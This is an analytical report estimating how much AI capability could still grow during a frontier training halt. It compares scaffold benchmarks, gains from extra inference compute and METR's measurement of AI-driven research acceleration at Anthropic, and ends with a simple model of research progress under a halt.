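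Rodionov tested whether a scaffold built for one kind of task still helps a model that already has good general tools. His general agent could run code, keep files and reorganise its records freely, and it had a description of how the games work. His specialised agent had no extra information about any game's rules. Its software sorted the record by level and attempt, required the model to maintain a written account of the game, and restarted lost games automatically. He ran both on all 25 public games, usually three times. The general agent's scores are from runs with the stop-and-report instruction, and the last column compares token costs.

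| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Specialised agent | Gap in points | Share of the shortfall from 100% that the specialised agent removed | Cost of specialised agent relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18.3 | 28% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 18.8 | 39% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 14.9 | 66% | 1.6 times |
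| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 6.9 | 76% | 1.5 times |

The specialised scaffold's advantage shrinks in percentage points as the model gets stronger, but grows as a share of the remaining shortfall. A model that already scores 91% can't gain 18 points, so scores are too close to the test's ceiling to show whether scaffolds are losing their value. The specialised agent also used more tokens every time, so some of its advantage may come from extra inference.

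When Rodionov gave the general agent only the specialised agent's automatic restarts, the gap between the two shrank by between about a third and three-fifths. The general agent already had instructions on when to restart, so the change added no new information. Using a script for restarts may have made them more reliable, or it may have led the model to do more inference or to do it at different points. Rodionov's experiments can't separate these explanations.

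His other tests show that a change that helps on one task may not help on another. The stop-and-report instruction raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. More experience in memory doesn't always help either, since GPT-5.5 scored lower on the test maze after playing seven practice mazes.

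The best evidence that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds is shrinking comes from machine-learning engineering, which is much closer to AI research than puzzle games are. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared scaffolds on tasks from MLE-bench, a test made from past contests to train the most accurate predictive model. Each scaffold ran the same model on the same hardware for the same time, usually 24 hours, and the paper counted how often an agent's result would have won a medal in the original contest. Most experiments used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

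One study began with a model that could only reply to a message with a complete program and see the error report if the program failed. Giving the model direct access to files and a command line produced the largest improvement in the study. Further scaffolding added very little. There was no significant difference between four strategies for deciding which earlier attempt to build on. The model won medals more often in a single long session, where it managed its own work with a few simple tools, than with any of the four strategies.

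Dividing the work among agents did not help either. On 14 of the tasks, the single session won medals 55.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when it could delegate to other agents. Three independent sessions on one machine reached 52.4%, and three sessions that could message each other reached 33.3%. The first two differences from the single session could be chance, but the third probably isn't.

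Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four published scaffolds on 30 tasks. With GLM 5.2, their single session won medals 62.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four scaffolds. With Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, one elaborate scaffold did better on average than the single session, but the difference was within the margin of error. They suggest that developers now train models inside loops of writing, running and correcting code, so the models have learned to do what scaffolds used to organise for them. This explanation is plausible and fits the weaker model's result, but it is still a guess, because they compared existing models and did not vary the training.

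The study may be biased because the researchers' own agent won, although they fixed bugs in the rival scaffolds and tried several configurations of them. It does avoid the main problem with ARC-AGI-3. The medal rate was 62.5%, which left plenty of room for a better scaffold to improve on it, but none did.

The 2026 results suggest that letting a model keep its reasoning, run code and read files matters a great deal, and that further refinements matter much less. Removing one of these basics can lower a model's score by tens of points, as the ARC-AGI-3 setups and the message-only model both show. But any serious developer supplies them before a model is finished, so few such gains would remain after a halt. That leaves refinements like those tested by Rodionov and by Brilliantov and colleagues, which ranged from worthless to fairly valuable depending on the task.

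### What decides the size of the gain under a halt

This gain depends most on how well the developer had elicited the model by the time of the halt. After six months on sale, a model has had thousands of outsiders looking for better ways to use it. Almost no outsiders will have worked with a model that finished training the week before the halt, and the developer may not yet have adapted its agent software to that model. If two companies halted on the same day with equally good weights, the one with the newer model would have more to gain.

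Elicitation is also uneven across tasks. Developers put a lot of effort into eliciting programming ability, because customers pay for it and tests for it are plentiful, but few people may have tried the same model on a specialised branch of physics. Gusev and Bernal Neira's coding agents did useful research in areas like that with ordinary tools. During a long halt, many gains would probably come from neglected areas, and a standard programming test would not measure them.

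The gains also depend on whether the halt allows fine-tuning. If it does, developers can use fine-tuning to correct the weaknesses that users find, and METR's figures suggest that this can be worth more than scaffolding. If the weights are frozen, people have to use software to work around every weakness. Normally, a scaffold often becomes redundant when the developer trains the next model to do the same thing without it. Freezing the weights would prevent this, so scaffolds would stay useful for longer, though each one might add less than in the past.

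It is harder to say whether the gain runs out. Better organisation may make a model use its abilities more reliably, but only up to a limit. New tools are more open-ended, since people can always connect a model to another database, simulator or laboratory instrument. Evidence from software engineering suggests that gains run out early. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sghaier and others that followed 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds with the model held constant and found no statistically significant improvement on a standard test. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had expected further gains because researchers kept improving on earlier techniques and combining them. The finding and the forecast are compatible if the easy gains are now gone in software engineering, the best-explored field, and other fields are some years behind.

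### Estimating the gain from older models

An older model is a natural stand-in for a halted one, because its weights stopped changing while people went on building software for it. An analyst could proceed like this:

1. Choose a model with a fixed, dated checkpoint, and find its score with the best setup that anyone was using on its release date, including its developer.
2. Run the same checkpoint in the best scaffolds available three, six and twelve months later. Use tasks that the scaffold builders have not seen, and keep the inference budget the same.
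3. See whether the gains level off while the test still has room to show more.
4. Repeat this with several models, to find out whether newer ones gain less.
5. Compare the gain with the improvement that the next model brought on the same tasks in the original setup.

The dated checkpoint matters because companies often update a model without changing its name. GPT-4 seemed to get much better after its release, but some of the improvement came from further post-training, which a halt might forbid.

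The estimated gain for Sol depends heavily on the starting score. Its highest score on the public games is 97.9%, which Rodionov's specialised agent reached in the autumn. That is about 85 points above the official 13.3%, and about 60 above the 38.3% that Sol scored with OpenAI's usual memory settings. It is only 8 points above the 89.6% scored by Codex with a plain instruction. The 8-point gain is the closest of the three to what would have remained available after a halt, because Codex was already an ordinary OpenAI product when Sol came out. It may be slightly too low, since Rodionov used an autumn version of Codex, which was probably somewhat better than July's.

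The same caution applies to other large gains. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, got a score of 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The two scores may not cover the same games, and the official setup again left out basic software that customers already had.

When scores approach a test's maximum, it is more informative to compare a scaffold's gain with the gain from the next model. In Rodionov's experiments, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% with the plain general agent at the extra-high reasoning setting and 71.1% with the specialised scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% with the plain agent at the same setting. On these games, the scaffold therefore improved the score about as much as moving to the new model did, although it used nearly four times as many tokens. This comparison is like a compute-equivalent gain, but it uses the next model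 instead of extra training compute as the yardstick, and it requires no secret figures. It can also be a first step towards expressing the gain in months. But the equivalence holds only for these games, and the new model was also better at many other things.

Gains measured on older models can understate or overstate the gains to expect during a halt. Scaffold builders usually move on when a better model appears, so nobody knows what GPT-5.5 could do after two years of sustained work on its scaffolds. The best frozen model would get such work during a long halt, including from researchers who could no longer train models. But people who improve an old model's scaffold today can borrow ideas from newer models or have those models write the software, and no newer models would be available during a halt. Public tests also bias the estimates upward, because the builders of Schema and similar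 scaffolds could study the games on which they reported their scores.

Current evidence suggests that a model that already has good agent software could gain anywhere from nothing measurable, as in machine-learning engineering, to about as much as one new model would add on a narrow set of tasks, as with GPT-5.5 and the puzzle games. The lower end is the better guess for fields where developers have already done a lot of this work, including much of the coding in AI research. Most of the gain would probably come within the first few months. Schema raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% within weeks of its release, and two more months of work by others added less than 3 points.

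## Estimating gains from more computing power at inference

After a halt on frontier training, a company can use the chips it had been using for training to run its existing models. More chips will keep arriving, because developers sign contracts for data centres years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes commitments by Anthropic worth at least $542 billion, some for capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its budget for 2025.

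Running models on more chips brings diminishing gains in capability. On many tasks, performance rises at best with the logarithm of inference compute, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last.

### Three uses for the extra computing power

Suppose a company wants its model to prove a theorem. It can let the model reason for ten hours instead of one, which gives the model time to try an idea, find that it fails and try another. It can also start a hundred separate attempts at the same theorem and keep any that succeed. If the company has a hundred theorems to prove, it can give each one to a different copy of the model.

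Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can both let a model solve harder problems, because it may find a proof only after nine hours or on its ninetieth attempt. Giving copies of the model different theorems increases the amount of work they do without making any copy more capable. A large amount of ordinary work can still matter, especially when the copies do AI research.

The largest efforts of 2026 combined long reasoning with many attempts. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an unreleased Claude model worked on the Riemann zeta function in August. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It proved that more than 66% of the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a particular line. The previous best was about 42%. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow used about 4,000 times as many tokens.

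Even the fluid-flow proof was cheap by the standards of a large AI company. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the computing cost OpenAI about $1 million and would have cost a customer several million to about ten million. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 comes to about $137 million a day. Such a company can therefore already spend this much on any single problem it cares about. The chips freed by a halt would mainly let it make the same effort on many more problems.

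### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts all fail about 36% of the time, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. Sixty attempts would raise this to about 95%. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success is only about 2% for 20 attempts and less than 6% for 60. If the model has no chance of success, more attempts don't help.

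A correct answer is of little use unless someone can recognise it. Twenty attempts that each have a 5% chance of being correct produce, on average, one correct answer and 19 wrong ones, so picking one at random still gives a 5% chance of being right. A computer can check a formal proof reliably, and tests can catch many errors in a program, but there may be no quick way to check a business plan or a medical opinion.

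An imperfect test can remove much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it would accept those 50 and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers would be right. Running the model more often would produce more accepted answers, but the proportion that are right would rise only if the test improved.

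Real attempts are also less independent than the formula requires. All copies of a model have the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a large set and no chance on the rest, so that its average success rate is 5%. Twenty attempts per task would then solve about 44% of the set, not the 64% that the formula gives for the average rate, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Estimates based only on the average success rate will therefore overstate the gains from repeated attempts.

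Attempts within one session are even more alike, because the model can see what it has already tried. The UK AI Security Institute let models submit repeated answers in one session and stopped a run when three or more consecutive answers were essentially the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on three of the five main benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the unsuccessful runs ended this way, with part of the token budget unspent.

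### How much computing power a halt frees

Suppose a company uses 40% of its computing power for training, 20% for inference in its own research, and the remaining 40% for experiments and customers. If it moves all the training compute to research inference, the share for research inference triples, from 20% to 60%. The multiplier depends on both starting shares, so a company that used 40% for training but only 5% for research inference would end up with nine times as much for research inference.

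Published estimates suggest that 40% is too high for a halt that stops only final training runs, which produce the released versions of models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, not counting what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. About $500 million of the research and development spending went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

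The pattern at OpenAI also held at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made the same calculation for them after both had published their accounts for stock market listings. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's figures for spending on inference. The last column is the product of the two before it, and is approximate because those two columns cover slightly different periods for the Chinese companies.

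| Company | Research and development, as a share of compute spending | Final training runs, as a share of research and development | Final training runs, as a share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 7% |
| MiniMax, mostly 2025 | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | Not published | Unknown |

More recent figures separate computing power used for research from that used to serve customers, but they don't show how much goes to training runs. In a calculation about GPT-5, Epoch AI assumed that about 40% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers,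 by the filing's estimate.

Adding OpenAI's 7% to a research inference share of 20% would increase that share by only about a third. This estimate may be too low for a real halt, because Epoch AI counted only released or announced models, while a halt would also stop large runs whose models never come out. Reinforcement learning has also grown since 2024, and a halt may cover it. The figures are also yearly averages. Epoch AI assumed GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, so a halt in the middle of such a run would free far more chips at once than the yearly share suggests.

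The calculation also needs the amount of computing power companies use to run models for their own research, which none of these estimates covers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 will use 5–10% of its computing power to run AI systems that do research and about 20% for training runs. Moving the training share to those systems would multiply their computing power by three to five. That forecast is for a company that has automated much of its research, and no company has published a comparable breakdown of its actual computing use.

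New data centres could add more research inference than the freed chips. If the company in the first example also tripled its total computing power during the halt and kept the new allocation, it would have nine times as much research inference as before. A single halted company could also rent computing power from others, as Anthropic already does from SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If all five halted at once, they would compete for the same spare chips.

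### How performance rises with inference compute

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Each model could use millions of tokens, with long records compacted, and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model received this feedback.

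The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the limit in the experiment. The last column converts this to the gain from a tenfold increase in the budget, assuming that performance rises with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
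| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little, but its budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The ten models that the institute tested on hacking exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, were also all still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly. The two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally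 kept improving.

With a large budget, the newer models in the study solved harder problems than the older ones, and did so more reliably. A halt would keep this ability at the level of the last model trained, so an analyst with curves only for older models may underestimate what the newest one could do with more computing power.

Knowing whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received this feedback and 9 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Even the runs without feedback got credit if any submission was correct, so someone who has to choose one answer unaided would usually gain less. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

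The same budget can also go to one long run or ten short ones. Ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, again counting a question as solved if any run answered it correctly. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Hard mathematics needs a long chain of work, so an attempt that ends too early may achieve nothing.

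Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making graphics-chip code run faster. Every agent improved throughout. To compare the speed of improvement across problems, the researchers used Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by who beats whom.

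Gains on this scale can be compared with the gain from making more independent attempts. Suppose one team makes n attempts at a problem and another makes m, all with the same model. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first team wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. In the Elo system, odds of ten to one correspond to a difference of 400 points, so making ten times as many independent attempts adds 400 points on any problem.

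Several agents at first improved faster than this because they learned from their own earlier work. But when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, they found that all four agents had fallen behind it by the largest budgets. At that point, starting over was a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions produced a rating 264 points higher than one long session, which means a better result about 82% of the time. Ten sessions did worse than three. In a programming contest, the best human competitors kept improving for days and overtook the agents, whose progress had flattened within a day.

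Elo ratings show which agent wins but not by how much. An agent could gain 400 points by making its program 1% faster or by making it twice as fast. The study is therefore better evidence about how to divide a budget than about how much capability the budget adds.

Agents that share their work can make good use of more calls before starting again becomes the better choice. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system for writing programs with proofs of correctness, in which a team of agents divides a task into smaller goals. The paper reports that giving more calls to one team was better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents working step by step, that point came at about 22 calls.

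In AI research, extra computing power at inference has brought only small measured gains. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents assigned to improve other models through post-training. On school mathematics, an agent that drew on past experience and used more tokens gained one point for every 3.7 million extra tokens. On a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent refined its original strategy with the extra tokens but did not find a better one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design AI experiments, found only a slight average improvement when Claude Opus 5 did much more thinking.

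METR's time horizon shows the same pattern on longer tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites 2025 work that found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on this measure, even though a time horizon has no maximum score. Those models are now old, and McFadyen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect newer ones to do better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a smaller model that uses inference compute well can outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning problems.

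These measurements allow a rough estimate for the company with nine times as much research inference. If it raised the budget for every task to nine times the usual budget in the table, it might gain about 11 points on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and almost nothing on HealthBench. The gains would be smaller if it already used larger budgets, as a leading developer probably does on its most important work. It could instead keep the budget per task fixed and do nine times as many tasks, but it would not have enough chips to do both.

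### What limits the use of the freed chips

Some chips will be less useful for inference than they were for training. A training cluster connects thousands of chips so they can work on one model, and much of that expensive network adds little when each copy of a model needs only a few chips. Inference also tends to leave more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, as Denain and Wu note, because generating text one token at a time depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory.

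The largest developers would probably have only modest difficulty switching chips from training to inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the chips that a halt frees from it were already doing similar work. According to Forlini, Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to four families of chips from different suppliers. A company with one specialised training cluster and no such software would lose more in the switch.

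Customers would compete for the chips too. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar of computing. A halted company would still have to pay for its data centres, and the obvious way is to sell more access to its existing models. If it gave half of the freed 40% to customers, its research inference would double instead of tripling. Customers would get more work done, but the halt's designers would need to count that work separately from any increase in the difficulty of the tasks the models can do.

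Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic while developing competing AI products, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own needs first. If a halt also covered these suppliers, they would have chips of their own to spare, although their products would still need some of them.

People may also be unable to check everything the extra copies produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect that reviewing what their agents wrote in a few weeks would take them months. More chips would have added to the work awaiting review without helping the two researchers find the good results sooner. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where software can check much of the work, so extra inference compute is likely to bring the largest gains in those fields.

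The remaining gains would arrive at different speeds. A company could move its freed chips to inference within days or weeks, for a one-time gain. New data centres would keep adding computing power for years, but with logarithmic returns, each tripling of computing power adds only about as much performance as the one before. If computing power grew more slowly after the halt because investors saw less reason to build, the yearly gain would shrink too.

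## Estimating what existing models add by doing AI research

A company under a training halt can still use copies of its models to do AI research. This use needs its own estimate because the results can speed up the research itself. If the copies find a way to run the model with less compute, the company can run more copies, which can look for further improvements. A halt makes this effect much weaker, because the research no longer produces better models to take over the work, but the company keeps the help its existing models already give. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that by late 2026 AI was making the company's progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise have been.

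### How much research models already do

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production software as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Infobae (2026) reported from Anthropic's October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

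Writing 45 times as much code does not make a company's research 45 times faster. A model may write longer programs than a person would, and some of the code goes into experiments that nobody would have tried when code took more work to write. Coding is also only part of research. If coding once took half of a project's time and now takes none, the project finishes at most twice as fast.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and they may misjudge who led a project. The figure also doesn't show how much each piece of work mattered, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people kept the most important parts, as seems to have happened. Bot Mutiny's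 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Employees' impressions are even less reliable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic staff estimated that they did their own work about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model. METR considered these polls very loose evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing (METR, 2026). It also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated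 answers to such questions.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

In 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how much work the models did. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

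The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR included unreleased models and dated them by the day they became available to most employees. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Under different assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

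If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal speed would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another possibility is that one unusually good model raised the score without any lasting change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, because they continue the steeper trend. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits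 well. If that is right, the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's main figure.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which would be very useful for predicting what happens under a halt.

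METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what AI adds. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, then the rate without this additional help would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 67% faster. If the new rate is only 1.3, AI makes progress about 23% faster, and if it is 3, AI more than doubles the speed. This calculation leaves out the smaller amount of help that models already gave before October 2025.

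Published estimates can lag well behind the best internal ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk in mid-July. An outsider who used the August statement to plan a halt would have had a roughly correct estimate of the speed-up, but it would probably have been slightly too low and some months old.

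### Which parts of research models do well

METR's estimate is for a whole company, including its people. *TasteVal* tests only one part of research, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It has eight tasks, such as selecting data for pre-training or making a model more resistant to hostile prompts. The model being tested chooses each experiment and describes it in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which is the same for every model tested, then writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

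Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions after 4 to 16 hours of paid preparation, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. *TasteVal* compares how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 got an average multiplier of 2.3, at about one-thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks. Models are getting much quicker at reaching a good result. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

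Several features of the test limit what it can predict about a real company. The tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, unlike a large training run, whose effects may take weeks to appear. The experts could not use AI to design their experiments, as most researchers at a leading company now can. The chip-time budget also leaves out the computing power the model uses to think, which a company under a halt would have to draw from the same stock of chips.

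*TasteVal* gives the model its research problem, but human researchers also choose which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to that choice by asking models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Current models are weak at this skill, though agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of it because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

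Models also have trouble abandoning an approach that is not working. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* examines 1,338 attempts by AI agents to improve small models through post-training. The agents were good at preparing data, running the training and repairing failures, and they improved on the starting model in every benchmark. But they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%), where a change of strategy means a different training algorithm, source of data or sequence of stages.

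The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, while Codex usually began with methods that adjust only a small number of parameters. In one experiment, a second agent reviewed the results and suggested improvements. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details, such as how to format the model's answers, but none of the 21 that required a new strategy. For one task, it wrote the reinforcement learning program but never ran it.

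A human could correct this with little effort. A single mid-run instruction to change strategy raised the final score by up to 17 points compared with letting the agent continue alone on the same remaining budget. The controlled experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and 10-hour runs, so newer agents may do better. Still, the result suggests that existing models would contribute most to a halted company's research if experienced people kept directing them.

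### The feedback loop and the step a halt removes

When models help to build their successors, research can accelerate through a loop with four steps:

1. Researchers use the best existing model to write code, design experiments and interpret results.
2. With its help, they find better training methods, data and software sooner.
3. The company trains a successor that uses these improvements.
4. The successor replaces the old model in research, and the cycle begins again.

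A training halt prevents the third step. Researchers can still use the old model to find improvements, but they cannot use those improvements to train a better research model. Every new high on *TasteVal* came from a newly trained model, so the three-month doubling time would not continue with the weights frozen. Most of the speed-up that METR measured also came from newly trained models, so companies could not expect it to grow as it otherwise would with each generation.

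The loop has a large influence on forecasts. *TasteVal* enters its results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. If the recent trend continues, the median arrival date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moves earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. A forecast for a halt should instead hold the multiplier near the last model's value, then add any gains that better scaffolds and more computing power can produce.

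### A simple model of research under a halt

Let S stand for the level of a company's AI software, meaning everything its researchers have discovered about building, training and running models. A simple equation for its growth is

dS/dt = k · R · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which S rises. R is research input, the amount of effective research that people and models do in a year. Both S and R equal 1 on the day of the halt. The constant k converts research into progress, and β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β = 0, the same amount of research always improves the software by the same percentage. If β = 1, it always adds the same absolute amount to S, which is a shrinking percentage as S grows.

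With β = 1, the last term equals 1 and the equation becomes dS/dt = kR. Suppose that no halt occurs and that R rises in proportion to S, because better software produces better AI researchers. Then dS/dt = kS, and S grows exponentially, as e^(kt), where t is time in years. If a halt fixes R at 1 instead, dS/dt = k and S grows linearly, as 1 + kt.

If k is 1 per year, S reaches 2.7 after one year without a halt and 2 with one. After two years, the figures are 7.4 and 3. In the first year, the halted company makes 58% of the progress it would have made without a halt. Over both years, it makes 31%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the values of k and β are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. They show why a halt that acts only on the loop would seem weak at first and become more effective later.

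The result is sensitive to β. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, with β = 2, S reaches 3 after two years without a halt and 2.2 with one. The halt removes less than half the progress in this case because the loop is weaker. If β is below 1, the loop is stronger and the halt removes more. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't use it to estimate β.

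S includes stored gains, so it can rise while existing systems get no better. This distinction affects the equation mainly through R, because an improvement can speed up research during the halt only if it helps the models, people or chips already doing the research.

### Why research input would keep rising

R would probably not stay at 1 for long. When a halt begins, a company may not yet have learned to use its latest model fully. In the discussion of METR's chart, dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effects. Some of the rise in Claude's share of research between February and August probably came from new models, and some from employees' growing willingness to delegate. Employees could keep learning what to delegate during a halt.

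Better scaffolds also raise R. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without three additions: a journal of past experiments, a library of instructions for common training tools, and an agent that diagnosed problems in each checkpoint. The task was to train a small base model to match the version its developer had post-trained. On average across three benchmarks, the plain agent closed 49% of the gap, and the agent with the additions closed 75%.

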